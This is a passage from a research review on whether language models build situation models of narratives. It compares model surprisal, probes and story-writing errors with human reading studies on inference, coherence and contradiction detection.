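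Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023), in *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, tested whether text prediction could produce the same effect. They ran the 60 original stories through six Dutch language models, once in full and once with only the last sentence. Without the story, all six models gave the ordinary ending ("salted") lower surprisal. With the story, that advantage disappeared in four of the models. In the other two, both Dutch versions of GPT-2, it reversed, as Nieuwland and van Berkum had found in people.

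This could mean that GPT-2 represents the peanut as a living thing, or that the human result does not depend on such a representation. To find out, Michaelov and colleagues tried something much simpler than a language model. They took word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers learned from the company that each word keeps, and averaged the vectors of all the words before the ending. They then measured the distance from this average to the vector of each ending:

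distance = 1 − cos(*v*(ending), average of *v*(word 1), …, *v*(word *n*))

An average of word vectors does not depend on word order, so it cannot represent who sang to whom. Even so, with two of the three sets of vectors, endings like "in love" were closer to the story than endings like "salted". Words such as "singing" and "crazy" seem to be enough to produce this result.

People may still understand the story by imagining a living peanut, but the N400 result is weaker evidence for this than researchers had thought. An average of word vectors can also reproduce the result, so reproducing it does not distinguish a language model from that simpler method.

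Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, repeated this experiment and two related ones in English, with ten models from GPT-2 to LLaMA 30B. In one story, a nurse comforts either a sailor or an oar after a boating accident. People's N400 to "oar" was high at first, but by the third mention it was no higher than their N400 to "sailor". The models' surprisal also fell steeply, but most models still showed a significant difference between the two words at the third mention, and only the largest matched people. Hanna and colleagues point out that a model could achieve this by copying, because "oar" has already appeared in the story.

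To give the models less context to exploit, they also used unfinished sentences such as "The chair spoke and began to". They compared the predictions for the next word with those after "The chair began to", and with those after the same phrase about a person. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*A* ‖ *O*) = Σ *A*(*w*) log [*A*(*w*) / *O*(*w*)]

Here *A*(*w*) is the probability of the next word *w* after the phrase about a person, and *O*(*w*) is its probability after the sentence about the talking chair. A lower divergence means the model treats the chair more like a person. Across 10,000 sentences, adding a single verb such as "spoke" moved every model's predictions closer to those for a person. For example, after a kilt "commented and started to", the most likely next word was "walk". There were exceptions, such as a telephone that sighed and began to "ring".

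However, speakers are usually people, so "spoke and began to" makes verbs about people more likely whatever the subject is. A model could ignore the chair and still do well. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural tests like theirs cannot show how the models adapt.

### A cake without decorations

A better test puts word associations in conflict with the situation described. For *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference*, Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues (2024) wrote 21 stories about everyday activities for which most readers have a schema. In one, Anne bakes a cake for a party. Early on, she gets out her cake decorations in one version and realises that she has none in another. A third version does not mention decorations at this point. In all three, she then mixes the batter, bakes the cake, frosts it and finally adds star-shaped sprinkles. On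 average, about 70 words separate the early event from the later one.

The 251 participants read the sentence about the later event more slowly if the story had ruled it out. When the story didn't mention the early event, their reading speed was about the same as when it did. They seem to have inferred the missing event from their schema for baking.

Hong and colleagues then measured surprisal in 20 language models. They first compared the version in which Anne has decorations with the version in which she doesn't. Both versions mention decorations, so a simple association between "decorations" and "sprinkles" should affect them equally. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and both sizes of Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, had higher surprisal at the mention of sprinkles when Anne had no decorations. GPT-2 showed no reliable difference at any size, nor did small versions of GPT-Neo and OPT. The evidence for most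 of the successful models is fairly weak, because with 20 models some will pass by chance. Hong and colleagues state that after correcting for this, most results other than that of the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 would not count as reliable.

The second comparison was between having no decorations and not mentioning them. People read the sentence faster when the story did not mention decorations. None of the eight models that Hong and colleagues tested here had reliably lower surprisal in that version, and the smaller GPT-3 model, curie, had higher surprisal. An earlier version of the paper, Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues (2023), gives GPT-3's figures for the cake story:

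| Early in the story | People's reading of the later event, across stories | GPT-3's probability for "added" | GPT-3's surprisal score for "added star-shaped sprinkles" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne gets out decorations | Fast | 0.09 | 20.31 |
| No mention of decorations | About as fast | 0.02 | 27.94 |
| Anne has no decorations | Slower | 0.01 | 27.98 |

GPT-3's surprisal at the sprinkles was almost the same when Anne had no decorations as when the story had not mentioned any. After "star-shaped", it gave the first part of "sprinkles" a probability of at least 0.96 in all three versions, including the one in which she had no decorations. Hong and colleagues suggest that the word "decorations" keeps surprisal low even when it is negated.

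Negation alone does not explain the failure. Hong and colleagues asked a later GPT-3.5 model directly whether decorations were available to Anne, and it answered over 90% of these questions correctly, even at the point just before the sprinkles appeared. They conclude that the larger models keep track of what is available but don't use their knowledge of everyday activities as people do.

Part of the difference may instead come from comparing surprisal with reading time. Surprisal measures how unpredictable a word was, while reading time also depends on how easily a reader can fit the word into the context after seeing it. A reader who did not foresee star-shaped sprinkles can still accept them at once, since people often decorate cakes. Any good predictor should give sprinkles a higher probability after a mention of decorations, so the gap between the first two rows of the table is not a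 mistake. The near-tie between the last two rows is harder to explain this way.

People were also less certain about these stories than their reading times suggest. Afterwards they rated from 0 to 7 how sure they were that each event had happened. Their average rating for the later event was 6.13 when the story stated the early event, 4.91 when the story left it out, and 3.79 when the story ruled it out, although all three versions stated that the later event happened. Some readers evidently resolved the conflict by doubting a sentence they had just read, and they would have had no reason to do so if they had modeled only the text.

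Hong and colleagues also removed all the text between the two events, to see whether the weaker models had failed because the early event was too far back. Most of them still failed. Surprisingly, the effect also disappeared in GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, probably because the shortened stories made little sense. In one, Julia checks in her luggage at the airport and in the next sentence picks it up at the baggage claim. A control for distance therefore needs filler that keeps the story coherent.

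All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and Hong and colleagues could not include GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities they needed. The study therefore does not indicate how current models would do.

### "Washed" and "was washing"

Another way to control for word associations is to change the situation while keeping almost every word. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) does this with verb aspect, the difference between "Rob washed the dishes" and "Rob was washing the dishes". The first presents the event as finished and the second as still going on. The paper's 16 stories came from earlier experiments on people. In one, Rob washed or was washing the dishes while Alisha watered the plants and arranged flowers in a vase. After several sentences about Alisha's terrible day, there was a loud noise. A dropped plate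 is a more plausible cause if Rob was still washing up.

They tested GPT-4o and six open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2 families, with 30 versions of each prompt. The first task was to judge whether a short phrase was true of the story. The table shows average accuracy and uses a story about Lena on the stairs as the example.

| Story | Phrase | Expected answer | Models | People |
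|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena ran down the stairs | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| Lena ran down the stairs | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| Lena was running down the stairs | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| Lena was running down the stairs | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

The expected answers in the last two rows are open to dispute. Someone who was running down the stairs may well have reached the bottom by the end of the story, so a careful reader could decline to choose "True" or "False". The models could answer "Both" or "Can't Decide", but they gave a response other than "True" or "False" in only 9% of cases. They seem to have treated the unfinished event as finished. They also did poorly on unfinished events without the surrounding story, so at least part of the problem is how they interpret the verb.

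In another task, de Langis and colleagues asked what had caused the noise. Like people, the models were more likely to name Rob's dishwashing when he "was washing" the dishes than when he "washed" them. Most models named it less often than people did, though the larger ones came closer. When Rob had "washed" the dishes, people still named it about a third of the time, much more often than the models did. De Langis and colleagues suggest that people interpret stories more flexibly to make them coherent.

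An association between "dishes" and "noise" cannot easily explain the effect on causes, because both versions contain both words. But a model may have learned that writers often use verb forms like "was washing" to set up an interruption, as in "He was washing the dishes when the phone rang". It could use this pattern without representing Rob at the sink.

No model resembled people on all the tasks. Llama 3.1 70B came close to people on the causes of events but not on whether the events were finished. If the model used one representation of Rob's dishwashing to answer both questions, its performance on the two should be more similar. The pattern resembles OLMo 2's conflicting answers about who moved the wine.

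### Pillows full of leaves

Some inferences depend on how bodies and objects work. In 2000, Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson tested people's sense of affordances, the actions an object makes possible. In one story, Marissa goes camping without her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. People find this sensible if she uses leaves and absurd if she uses water. Neither is a usual filling for a sweater, so knowing which words go together does little to help tell the two versions apart. Glenberg and Robertson found that word vectors from latent semantic analysis did not distinguish the sensible stories from the absurd ones. They argued that people understand such sentences by working out whether the actions would succeed for a human body.

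Cameron Jones and colleagues repeated the test in 2022 with newer language models. Only GPT-3 distinguished the sensible actions from the impossible ones, and its predictions accounted for about a third of the effect on people's judgements. A model can therefore learn some of this physical knowledge from text alone. The remaining two thirds could reflect people's bodily experience or the limits of a 2020 model.

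These materials control for association unusually well, but surprisal is not an ideal measure for them. Marissa could use many things besides leaves, so even a model that understood her problem perfectly might give "leaves" a low probability. Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, studied this difficulty with stories about odd choices of tool. People expect Mary to dig a hole with a shovel if she is boring, but if she is surprising, they find "fork" easier to read than "shovel", at least by the end of the sentence.

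Liu and colleagues measured surprisal in models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Describing Mary as surprising lowered the surprisal of "fork", but "shovel" still had the lower surprisal. The models may still have taken Mary's character into account. Suppose that a model gives "shovel" a probability of 0.3 and divides the other 0.7 equally among 50 unusual tools. Each unusual tool has a probability of 0.014 and a surprisal of about 6.2 bits, compared with 1.7 bits for "shovel". The model has correctly predicted that Mary will probably use an unusual tool, even though each one is less probable than the shovel.

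A second experiment supports this explanation. When Liu and colleagues had models complete the sentences, the models named more varied and less typical tools if Mary was described as surprising. In a third experiment, they asked GPT-5 and two Qwen reasoning models to rate how expected the tool was. When Mary was described as surprising, these models rated "fork" as more expected than "shovel", as people's reading times would suggest. They did less well with hints subtler than a description of her character. For example, none of them showed the human preference when the only hint was that two people were exchanging text messages, which people usually send because they have something worth reporting.

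The models wrote out their reasoning before giving ratings, so the ratings are poor evidence of what the models represent as they read. But they show that a model can judge that a word fits even when its next-word probabilities favour another. Surprisal tests may therefore miss inferences that a model can make.

### How much of the earlier story matters

Psychologists also compare surprisal with reading times for whole passages that were not written to test a particular inference. Carter, Keller and Hoffman (2024), in *Predicting long context effects using surprisal*, collected reading times from 289 people for passages that varied in coherence. Coherence affected how people read the passages but had no effect on GPT-2's surprisal, which predicted reading times only early in the target sentence. A reader building a situation model should benefit when each sentence fits with the last, so the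 lack of a coherence effect on surprisal is evidence against GPT-2 having built one.

Yet GPT-2's predictions become more like people's when it has more of the text. In *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, Kajikawa and colleagues (2026) gave four sizes of GPT-2 between 1 and 1,023 tokens of context and measured how much the models' surprisal improved a statistical prediction of reading times. In many cases, the fit reached a first peak at 2 to 4 tokens, worsened, and then rose to its highest level at roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens. Kajikawa and colleagues suggest that reading times reflect both a limited memory for recent words and a longer-lasting representation of the story.

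Kajikawa and colleagues suspected that the longer context helps because it shows which expressions refer to the same person or thing. To test this, they replaced earlier mentions of anyone or anything that appeared more than once with pronouns. In the altered version of a story about a buffalo hunter who enters a bar, the customers leave their tables as "he" pushes open the doors, and another "he" stays behind and leers at "him". The researchers gave GPT-2 the altered context, measured its surprisal at the original words, and compared that surprisal with the reading times of people who had read the original text. With the longest context, surprisal lost between 16.5% and 42.4% of its predictive power, depending on the dataset and the measure of reading time.

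As a control, they instead replaced things that appeared only once. This altered about as many tokens but usually did less damage, so the loss does not come simply from filling a text with pronouns. The exception was Provo, a collection of passages only about 60 tokens long, where the two changes had similar effects.

The control does not rule out the possibility that GPT-2 relies on copying repeated words. Things that appear more than once often appear under the same name. When Kajikawa and colleagues replace "the hunter" with "he", they remove both a link between two mentions of one man and a word that GPT-2 could have copied when "hunter" came up again. Replacing things that appear only once, as the control does, removes far fewer such words. Replacing repeated names with different descriptions of the same person could separate the two explanations, because the story would still make clear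 who is who but the model would have no repeated name to copy. Even a model that passed this test might only have a textbase with the right links, which is the weak form of integration among the five criteria.

Copying could also help to reconcile the two studies, since earlier words can improve GPT-2's predictions whether or not the passage is coherent. But copying is not the whole explanation, because Kajikawa and colleagues found that longer context lowered surprisal most for proper names, which a model can copy most easily, without reliably improving the fit to reading times for those names. The fit improved most for common nouns, verbs and a few other kinds of word.

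### Where one event ends and another begins

If readers build a situation model out of events, they should notice when one event ends. Psychologists measure this by asking people to mark the boundaries between events in a story. In *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans* (2023), Michelmann, Norman and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002, which they call GPT-3) the transcripts of three spoken stories. They told it to copy each story word for word and start a new line whenever an event ended. They then compared its boundaries with the consensus of people who had pressed a button at each boundary while listening. On average, the model's boundaries were closer to the consensus than individual listeners' were.

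This is less impressive than it sounds, because an individual listener may press too often, too rarely or a moment too late, and a model that avoided these errors could beat most listeners without understanding the story any better. The model also divided two of the stories into many more events than the consensus did, 139 instead of 30 in one and 88 instead of 43 in the other.

Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea with GPT-4 and Llama 3 in *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments*, using three passages of about 1,500 words from Trevor Noah's memoir *Born a Crime*. They removed paragraph breaks, which would have revealed some of the event boundaries. Twenty people marked event boundaries in the same passages, and their boundaries agreed more with the models' than with one another's.

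Both studies mainly aimed to make language models useful for research on memory, and these results do that. They are weak evidence of situation models, because writers often signal a new event with a phrase such as "The next morning" or the name of a new place. A stricter test would remove such phrases and check whether the model still marks a boundary when, for example, a character is on a train in one sentence and ordering soup in the next. It would also add sentences that mention a new place without anyone going there.

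*Surprising narrative events elicit convergent responses in the brain* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to estimate how surprising each event in two stories was. The model repeatedly continued the stories from every point, and the researchers measured how far the hidden states for its continuations were from those for the actual text. When the continuations were 20 words long, this distance correlated with listeners' ratings of surprise in both stories (*r* = 0.38 and 0.69). When they were one word long, the correlation was 0.38 in one story and −0.46 in the other. In the one story with brain scans, the distance for 20 words also correlated with a measure of surprise based on the listeners' brain activity (*r* = 0.32).

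The longer continuations probably work better because they capture what a passage is about rather than the choice of one word, which is a good reason to prefer them to ordinary surprisal for studying events. But the sample is small, with fewer than a hundred events across two stories, and a sudden change of topic would surprise both a listener with a situation model and a program that only follows topics.

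### What a surprisal effect can establish

A surprisal effect alone shows only that something in the context changed the model's predictions. To attribute the change to the situation, researchers need to compare two texts that contain the same words but describe different situations.

The peanut story can be adapted in this way. Suppose that a peanut and an almond are in a kitchen. One of them dances and sings about a girl he has just met, while the other lies in a bowl. Half of the stories have the peanut singing and the other half have the almond singing, with no other difference. Every story ends with "The peanut was", and the researcher measures the surprisal *s* of "salted" and "in love":

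*P* = [*s*(salted) − *s*(in love)] when the peanut sings − [*s*(salted) − *s*(in love)] when the almond sings

The subtraction cancels any general preference for "salted" peanuts. An average of word vectors must give *P* = 0, because both stories contain the same words. *P* should be positive only if the model's predictions depend on which nut is singing. The order of the nuts should also vary, because otherwise a model could pass by linking the singing to the nut mentioned nearest to it.

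The cake story needs a similar change. Anne could have sprinkles but no candles in one version, and candles but no sprinkles in the other. Both versions would then mention sprinkles and say that something is missing, so neither the mention nor the negation alone could produce the effect.

If *P* is close to zero, the researcher should check whether the model has spread its probability over many other suitable words, such as "lovesick" or "smitten". The researcher could add up the probabilities of all the endings that suit a living peanut, and also ask the model directly which nut is in love. People should read the same stories, to see whether they also lose track of which nut was singing.

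A positive *P* would show that the model binds the singing to the right nut and uses this to predict something the story leaves unstated. The model might still be wrong about which nut is in the bowl, so each story needs several questions, as with the wine, to test whether the same representation supports other answers. A positive *P* would also leave open when the model made the inference. It could have represented the peanut as being in love from the first verse of the song, or worked this out only on reaching "The peanut was".

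## Tests with contradictions in stories

A reader who has a model of a story should notice when a new sentence contradicts it, even if that sentence fits the ones just before it. Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien tested this in 1993. In their best-known story, Mary is a health nut and a strict vegetarian, and later she orders a cheeseburger and fries. In another version, Mary never worries about her diet, but the rest is the same. People took longer to read about the cheeseburger when Mary was a vegetarian.

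Ordering food is normal in a restaurant, so the neighbouring sentences don't explain the delay. By the time the reader reaches this sentence, the description of Mary is no longer active in working memory. A reader who only linked each sentence to the previous one would read both versions at the same speed. Albrecht and O'Brien therefore concluded that people keep access to a model of the whole story and check new sentences against it, even when nothing nearby prompts them to.

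O'Brien and others later developed a simpler explanation. The words "Mary" and "cheeseburger" may automatically reactivate anything related in the reader's memory, including the fact that Mary doesn't eat meat. The reader would then notice the conflict without having kept an up-to-date model of Mary. In 1998, O'Brien and colleagues used a third version, in which the story explains that Mary's friend Joan had overheard people discussing a vegetarian and wrongly assumed that they meant Mary. Readers of this version have to change their existing representation, not just add to it, which Richter and Singer (2017) describe as updating. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) reports that such explanations reduce the conflict for readers but do not remove it. That favours the reactivation explanation, because the word "vegetarian" is still in memory, while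 an updated model of Mary would give readers no reason to hesitate.

Attention in a transformer can similarly link "cheeseburger" to "vegetarian" even when they are far apart in the text. So if a language model assigns "cheeseburger" a lower probability when the character is a vegetarian, it has connected two distant parts of the story, but it may have done so only on reaching the second part.

### Cheeseburgers and rain in the desert

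In a paper published a year after their study of "washed" and "was washing", De Langis and colleagues used 25 pairs of stories in this format. They took 18 from an experiment on human readers by Michelle Rizzella and O'Brien, and wrote the other seven with help from Claude and feedback from psychologists. In 15 pairs, a character acts against an established trait, as Mary does. In the other 10, an event conflicts with the setting, such as a rainstorm during a holiday in the desert.

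The researchers tested six open-weight models. Two of these, Qwen3 8B and a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, write out their reasoning before they answer. All six assigned the critical sentence a lower probability in the incoherent version. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict from a model's hidden states which version it had been given, and tested them on pairs not used in training. They also asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variations of the prompt.

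| Model | Mean rating, coherent | Mean rating, incoherent | Probe at the critical sentence | Probe at the end of the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.26 | 6.03 | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.47 | 4.61 | 94% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.63 | 6.61 | 80% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 6.21 | 5.53 | 96% | 82% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 6.17 | 5.00 | 84% | 63% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B, with reasoning | 6.17 | 5.97 | 85% | 60% |

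Some of the printed differences between the ratings do not match these means. For Llama 3.1 8B, the printed difference is 0.00, but the means are 0.23 apart. Either way, only two models lowered their rating by more than a point. A true-or-false question about coherence did not produce better results. The reasoning models sometimes reported problems that weren't there. Qwen3 8B, for instance, described it as odd that a man called Bill exercised before and after his walks.

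De Langis and colleagues conclude that these models lack a robust process for monitoring coherence. The ratings support this only weakly. A careful reader might give a 6 to an otherwise sensible story with one strange order, and the comparison with people covers reading times, not ratings. One of the three versions of the coherence question was also about the story's "quality", on a scale from poor to high coherence. A fairer test would be a more specific question, such as whether anything Mary does conflicts with what the story says about her.

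The drop in probe accuracy at the end of the story is also hard to interpret. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge two explanations. The models may lose the distinction as they process the rest of the story, or it may stay in the hidden states at the critical sentence, where later tokens can still access it through attention. The second seems more likely because those hidden states do not change as the story continues, so the same probe applied to the same token would be just as accurate after the last word. Copying the information to the story's final full stop would also do little to help predict the next words, which probably don't depend on Mary's diet.

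The ratings offer a rough check on whether the models had to carry the contradiction forward to use it. If they did, models with more accurate probes at the end should also separate the stories more in their ratings. Llama 3.1 70B fits this, as de Langis and colleagues point out. But the probe is just as accurate for Qwen 2.5 72B, whose ratings are only 0.68 apart, while Qwen3 8B's ratings are 1.17 apart despite a much less accurate probe. Qwen3 8B could, however, go back over the story in its written reasoning. It would be more useful to probe the last token of the question about coherence, where gathering what was registered earlier would help the model answer.

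### Two doubtful differences

The models seemed more sensitive to events that contradicted a story's setting than to actions that contradicted a character's trait. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on general knowledge, such as how rarely it rains in deserts, than on facts that only the story supplies. In this report's terms, they would be relying on a schema rather than a situation model.

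Part of this difference comes from the choice of measure. The researchers used perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token in bits, and subtracted the perplexity of the coherent version from that of the incoherent one. But the sentences about settings had higher perplexity even in the coherent version. On the original 18 pairs, Qwen 2.5 72B's mean perplexity rose from 6.1 to 13.3 for traits and from 14.5 to 27.6 for settings. The absolute increase was larger for settings, but perplexity rose by a factor of 2.2 for traits and 1.9 for settings, or about 1.1 and 0.9 extra bits per token. Across the six models, the factors ranged from 1.5 to 2.2 for traits and 1.5 to 2.1 for settings, so the two kinds of contradiction had similar effects on surprisal.

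The probes also did better on settings, which this argument does not explain, but the estimates are rough because there were only 10 pairs of one kind and 15 of the other. The comparison with people is even weaker. Rizzella and O'Brien's readers spent about as long on the critical sentences in stories about settings (1,968 milliseconds) as in stories about traits (1,914 milliseconds). These times do not show whether a contradiction slowed readers equally in both, and de Langis and colleagues did not test this because the human study was not designed for it.

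The second difference is surprise, so a probe that separates the two versions of a story might detect only that something unexpected has happened. De Langis, Öncel and colleagues left this question for later work in the 2025 version of their paper, then addressed it in the 2026 version with the stories in which Joan was mistaken about Mary. Probes separated incoherent stories from coherent ones with 80% to 92% accuracy, but incoherent stories from explained ones with only 41% to 64%, where chance is 50%. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models respond to learned expectations about stories and do not build a situation model.

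A third comparison, between explained stories and ordinary coherent ones, complicates this. If the hidden states registered only surprise, and the models found the cheeseburger surprising despite the explanation, the probes should have separated these stories easily, but they scored between 43% and 54%. If the models had instead understood the explanation, the probes should have failed to separate these stories, as they did, but should have separated explained stories from incoherent ones. The results fit neither account well. Scores as low as 41%, even at each model's best layer, suggest that there were too few stories for such a subtle comparison.

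### The apple that Megan did not eat

Another weakness of the stories about Mary is that a description of someone who ignores nutrition contains different words from a description of a vegetarian, and those words may make "cheeseburger" more or less likely by association. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with its Dutch materials. In one experiment, Megan finds a bowl of fruit in a hotel lobby, and the story ends with her eating an apple "again" the next morning. The table gives the order of the models' average surprisal across the story's four versions.

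| What Megan did first | Does "again" fit? | Surprisal at "apple" |
|---|---|---|
| Ate a yellow apple, but not a green apple | Yes | Lowest |
| Ate a yellow apple, but not a green pear | Yes | Second lowest |
| Ate a yellow pear, but not a green apple | No | Second highest |
| Ate a yellow pear, but not a green pear | No | Highest |

The third version can produce a coherence illusion in people. The apple that Megan did not eat makes the last sentence seem to fit, and people read that sentence faster than in the fourth version. All ten models that Takmaz and colleagues tested also had lower surprisal in the third version than in the fourth. Six were Dutch models, mostly small ones based on GPT-2 or GPT-Neo, and four were multilingual models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

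The illusion by itself is weak evidence for or against situation models, because the fourth version never mentions an apple before the last sentence. Jingcheng Niu and colleagues found in 2025 that language models give a higher probability to any word already in the prompt, relevant or not.

Comparing the second and third versions is more informative because they contain exactly the same words. The earlier "apple" is closer to the final one in the third version, so a model that merely repeats recent words should predict "apple" more strongly there. But all ten models assigned "apple" a higher probability in the second version, where Megan had eaten one. Their predictions therefore depended on which fruit she ate, which an average of word vectors could not capture.

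A model could do this just by giving less weight to a noun that follows a negation. A further experiment removed the negation by having a manager eat a pear and an assistant eat an apple, before the manager "again" eats an apple. The models still assigned lower surprisal to "apple" if the assistant had eaten one than if nobody had, so a matching event involving the wrong person skewed their predictions. With "too" instead of "again", the Dutch models had similar surprisal in the second and third kinds of version, so they did not apply the distinction consistently.

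Takmaz and colleagues attribute the illusion in both people and models to similarity-based memory retrieval, which is close to the reactivation account of Mary's cheeseburger. When they switched off 25 attention heads in a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2, surprisal changed in the first three versions of Megan's story but not in the fourth. They suggest that these heads track the connections that "again" requires, including illusory ones. A simpler possibility is that the heads find earlier mentions of the same word, since only the fourth version has none.

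### Whether stronger models notice

None of these models is close to the strongest current ones. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested better models, including GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on longer stories. They had a language model choose a fact from the first act of an old story and rewrite the whole story as if that fact were false. Then they joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. At least three people checked each result, and a story counted as having a plot hole only if most of them agreed. The main test has 207 of these stories and 207 unaltered ones, averaging 731 words.

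Most models were poor at detecting whether a story contained a contradiction. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, almost all of them did little better than chance, and allowing o1 and o3-mini more reasoning did not help. Some apparent false alarms may be correct, because the test labels every unaltered fairy tale as free of contradictions, even if it has one. But this cannot explain why the models did so much worse on longer stories.

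A more guided search gave better results. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of long stories, used a checker built from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The checker collects passages of a particular kind, such as statements about dates or a character's appearance, then compares them in pairs. To test it, the researchers had another model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The checker found 55% of the planted errors, and 88% of the errors it reported were planted ones. Two professional web novelists found only 14% to 17%, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. They worked through all 200 stories in two days for a dollar each, so their result probably underestimates what an attentive reader would find.

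The checker can succeed without a situation model. If a character has green eyes in one chapter and brown eyes in another, the checker can find the conflict by comparing two statements, both of which are in the textbase. A contradiction is a better test when no single earlier statement conflicts with the new one. Suppose Anna locks the cellar, gives Ben the only key, and watches him leave for Paris. If she opens the cellar that evening, the reader has to combine several events to see the problem.

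### Contradictions that models write

Researchers also look for contradictions in text that models produce. An early study, *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity* (Schuster and Linzen, 2022), tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on sentences that introduce one thing and deny another, such as "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat." A next sentence about "the dog" makes sense, but one about "the cat" usually does not. People nearly always chose the sensible continuation. GPT-3 usually preferred it too, but its preference could change when the same nouns appeared in a different order.

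Schuster and Linzen also had the models write the next sentence, beginning with "The". Of the references they examined, 22.3% for GPT-2 XL and 21.1% for GPT-3 were to something that, according to the text, did not exist. Given a sentence in which Chris managed to knit a hat but failed to knit a bag, GPT-3 wrote that the bag was "not stuffed". These models are old, and current ones should make this mistake less often.

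Li and colleagues tested newer models on much longer texts. They asked for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words in response to 2,000 prompts and used their checker to count errors per 10,000 words. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, 0.11, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.31 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.52. LongAlign-13B, an open model adapted for long texts, had the highest rate, 3.66. If the checker misses real errors as often as planted ones, GPT-5's true rate is closer to 0.18, or about one error in 55,000 words.

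The most common errors concerned factual details, such as names, quantities and appearances, followed by errors in time and plot. The original fact usually came in the first third of the story, and the contradiction tended to come towards the middle. The average gap between them was largest for errors in geography, at 31% of the story's length, and smallest for slips in narrative perspective, at 5%. Slips in perspective are faults in how the story is told, so only the other kinds of error are of much use for judging whether a model keeps track of the situation.

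The total number of errors rose roughly in proportion to story length. This is a little surprising if models gradually lose track of their stories, because a longer story contains more facts to contradict, so the number of errors per word should increase. One possible reason is that models seldom return to most of the details they introduce.

Interactive stories make it harder to avoid such details. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models narrate games based on 100 film synopses, while another model played a character and tried to skip or undo parts of the plot. After each turn, a separate checker looked for conflicts with established facts, the required plot or what the player had just done. The game ended at the first confirmed conflict.

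GPT-5.2 did best, but only 42% of its games were still running after 20 turns. One mistake ends a game, so if the risk were the same on every turn, this would mean a conflict on only about 4% of turns. Conflicts with established facts were the most common type, occurring in 40% of GPT-5.2's games and up to 68% of other models'. For example, a narrator put a character on a bridge and later described them standing in a doorway, without explaining how they got there.

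Some conflicts may occur because models tend to agree with the player. If the only key is inside a locked room and the player insists they took it yesterday, a narrator may accept the claim even if it represents the key's location correctly. Ma and colleagues therefore also tested a cooperative player, with GPT-4o mini as the narrator. The games lasted 46 turns on average, up from 22, but conflicts with established facts still occurred in 56% of them, down from 60%. Human experts reviewed 100 of this narrator's results and disputed only four of the conflicts, so errors by the checker do not explain the high rate.

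Giving GPT-4o mini a memory system that summarizes earlier events reduced conflicts with the required plot from 26% of games to 4%. Conflicts with established facts barely changed, from 60% to 59%, and the narrator ignored the player's actions more often. Ma and colleagues suspect that the summaries lose the details of those actions. A summary that records the alliance but not the bridge would help the model follow the plot but do little to help it track the character's location.

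### Training a model to represent the situation

If contradictions come from poor representations of the situation, better representations should reduce them. *Language Modeling with Latent Situations* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2022) tested this on two older models. The models had to write sensible next actions in a text adventure where the player searches a house for an object, and to judge whether each sentence of a five-sentence story was physically plausible.

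The small model, BART, had a second training objective. One part of the network learned to predict the next sentence from BART's internal representation of the text, and another learned to predict a description of the situation, such as "the chest is locked", from the same representation. Both objectives shaped the representation, but at test time BART wrote only its usual output, so any improvement had to come through that representation.

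Such descriptions take time to write, so the researchers also had the model infer missing ones. For a text *T* and the sentence *T*′ that follows it, they looked for the description *S* with the highest value of

*p*(*S* | *T*) × *p*(*T*′ | *S*)

A good description is likely given the text and makes the next sentence likely. For instance, if the player opens the chest in the next sentence, a description in which the chest is unlocked scores better than one in which it is locked.

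With 1,000 training examples, 79.4% of BART's actions in the game were coherent. This rose to 83.4% when 500 of the examples came with descriptions and the model inferred the rest, about the same as training on 10,000 examples without descriptions. On the plausibility task, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 43.6%, although the inferred descriptions did not contribute to this gain.

The results depended on which facts the network was trained to describe. Descriptions of the entire house, including rooms the player had not yet seen and the network had to guess about, gave 78.0%, no better than training without descriptions. Descriptions limited to known facts that could affect the next action gave 81.5%. These limited descriptions resemble the situation models in the weaker theory that Kaup and colleagues defend, in which a reader can leave many details open.

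Li and colleagues tested GPT-3 with prompts instead. Their examples included descriptions of the situation between sentences, and GPT-3 wrote its own descriptions before continuing. When every example included these descriptions, coherence in the game rose from 67.4% to 73.9%, and accuracy on the stories from 59.5% to 70.7%. Using the same space in the prompt for more examples without descriptions worked less well. But the researchers could afford to run each test only once, and, as with written reasoning, we can learn little about GPT-3's hidden states from the improvement.

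The BART result is better evidence. It suggests that some facts about the situation would have helped BART predict the next sentence, but that after ordinary training it either didn't represent them or couldn't easily use them. However, the gain was modest, and BART is tiny by current standards. A much larger model may already represent most of those facts.

### How much a lapse proves

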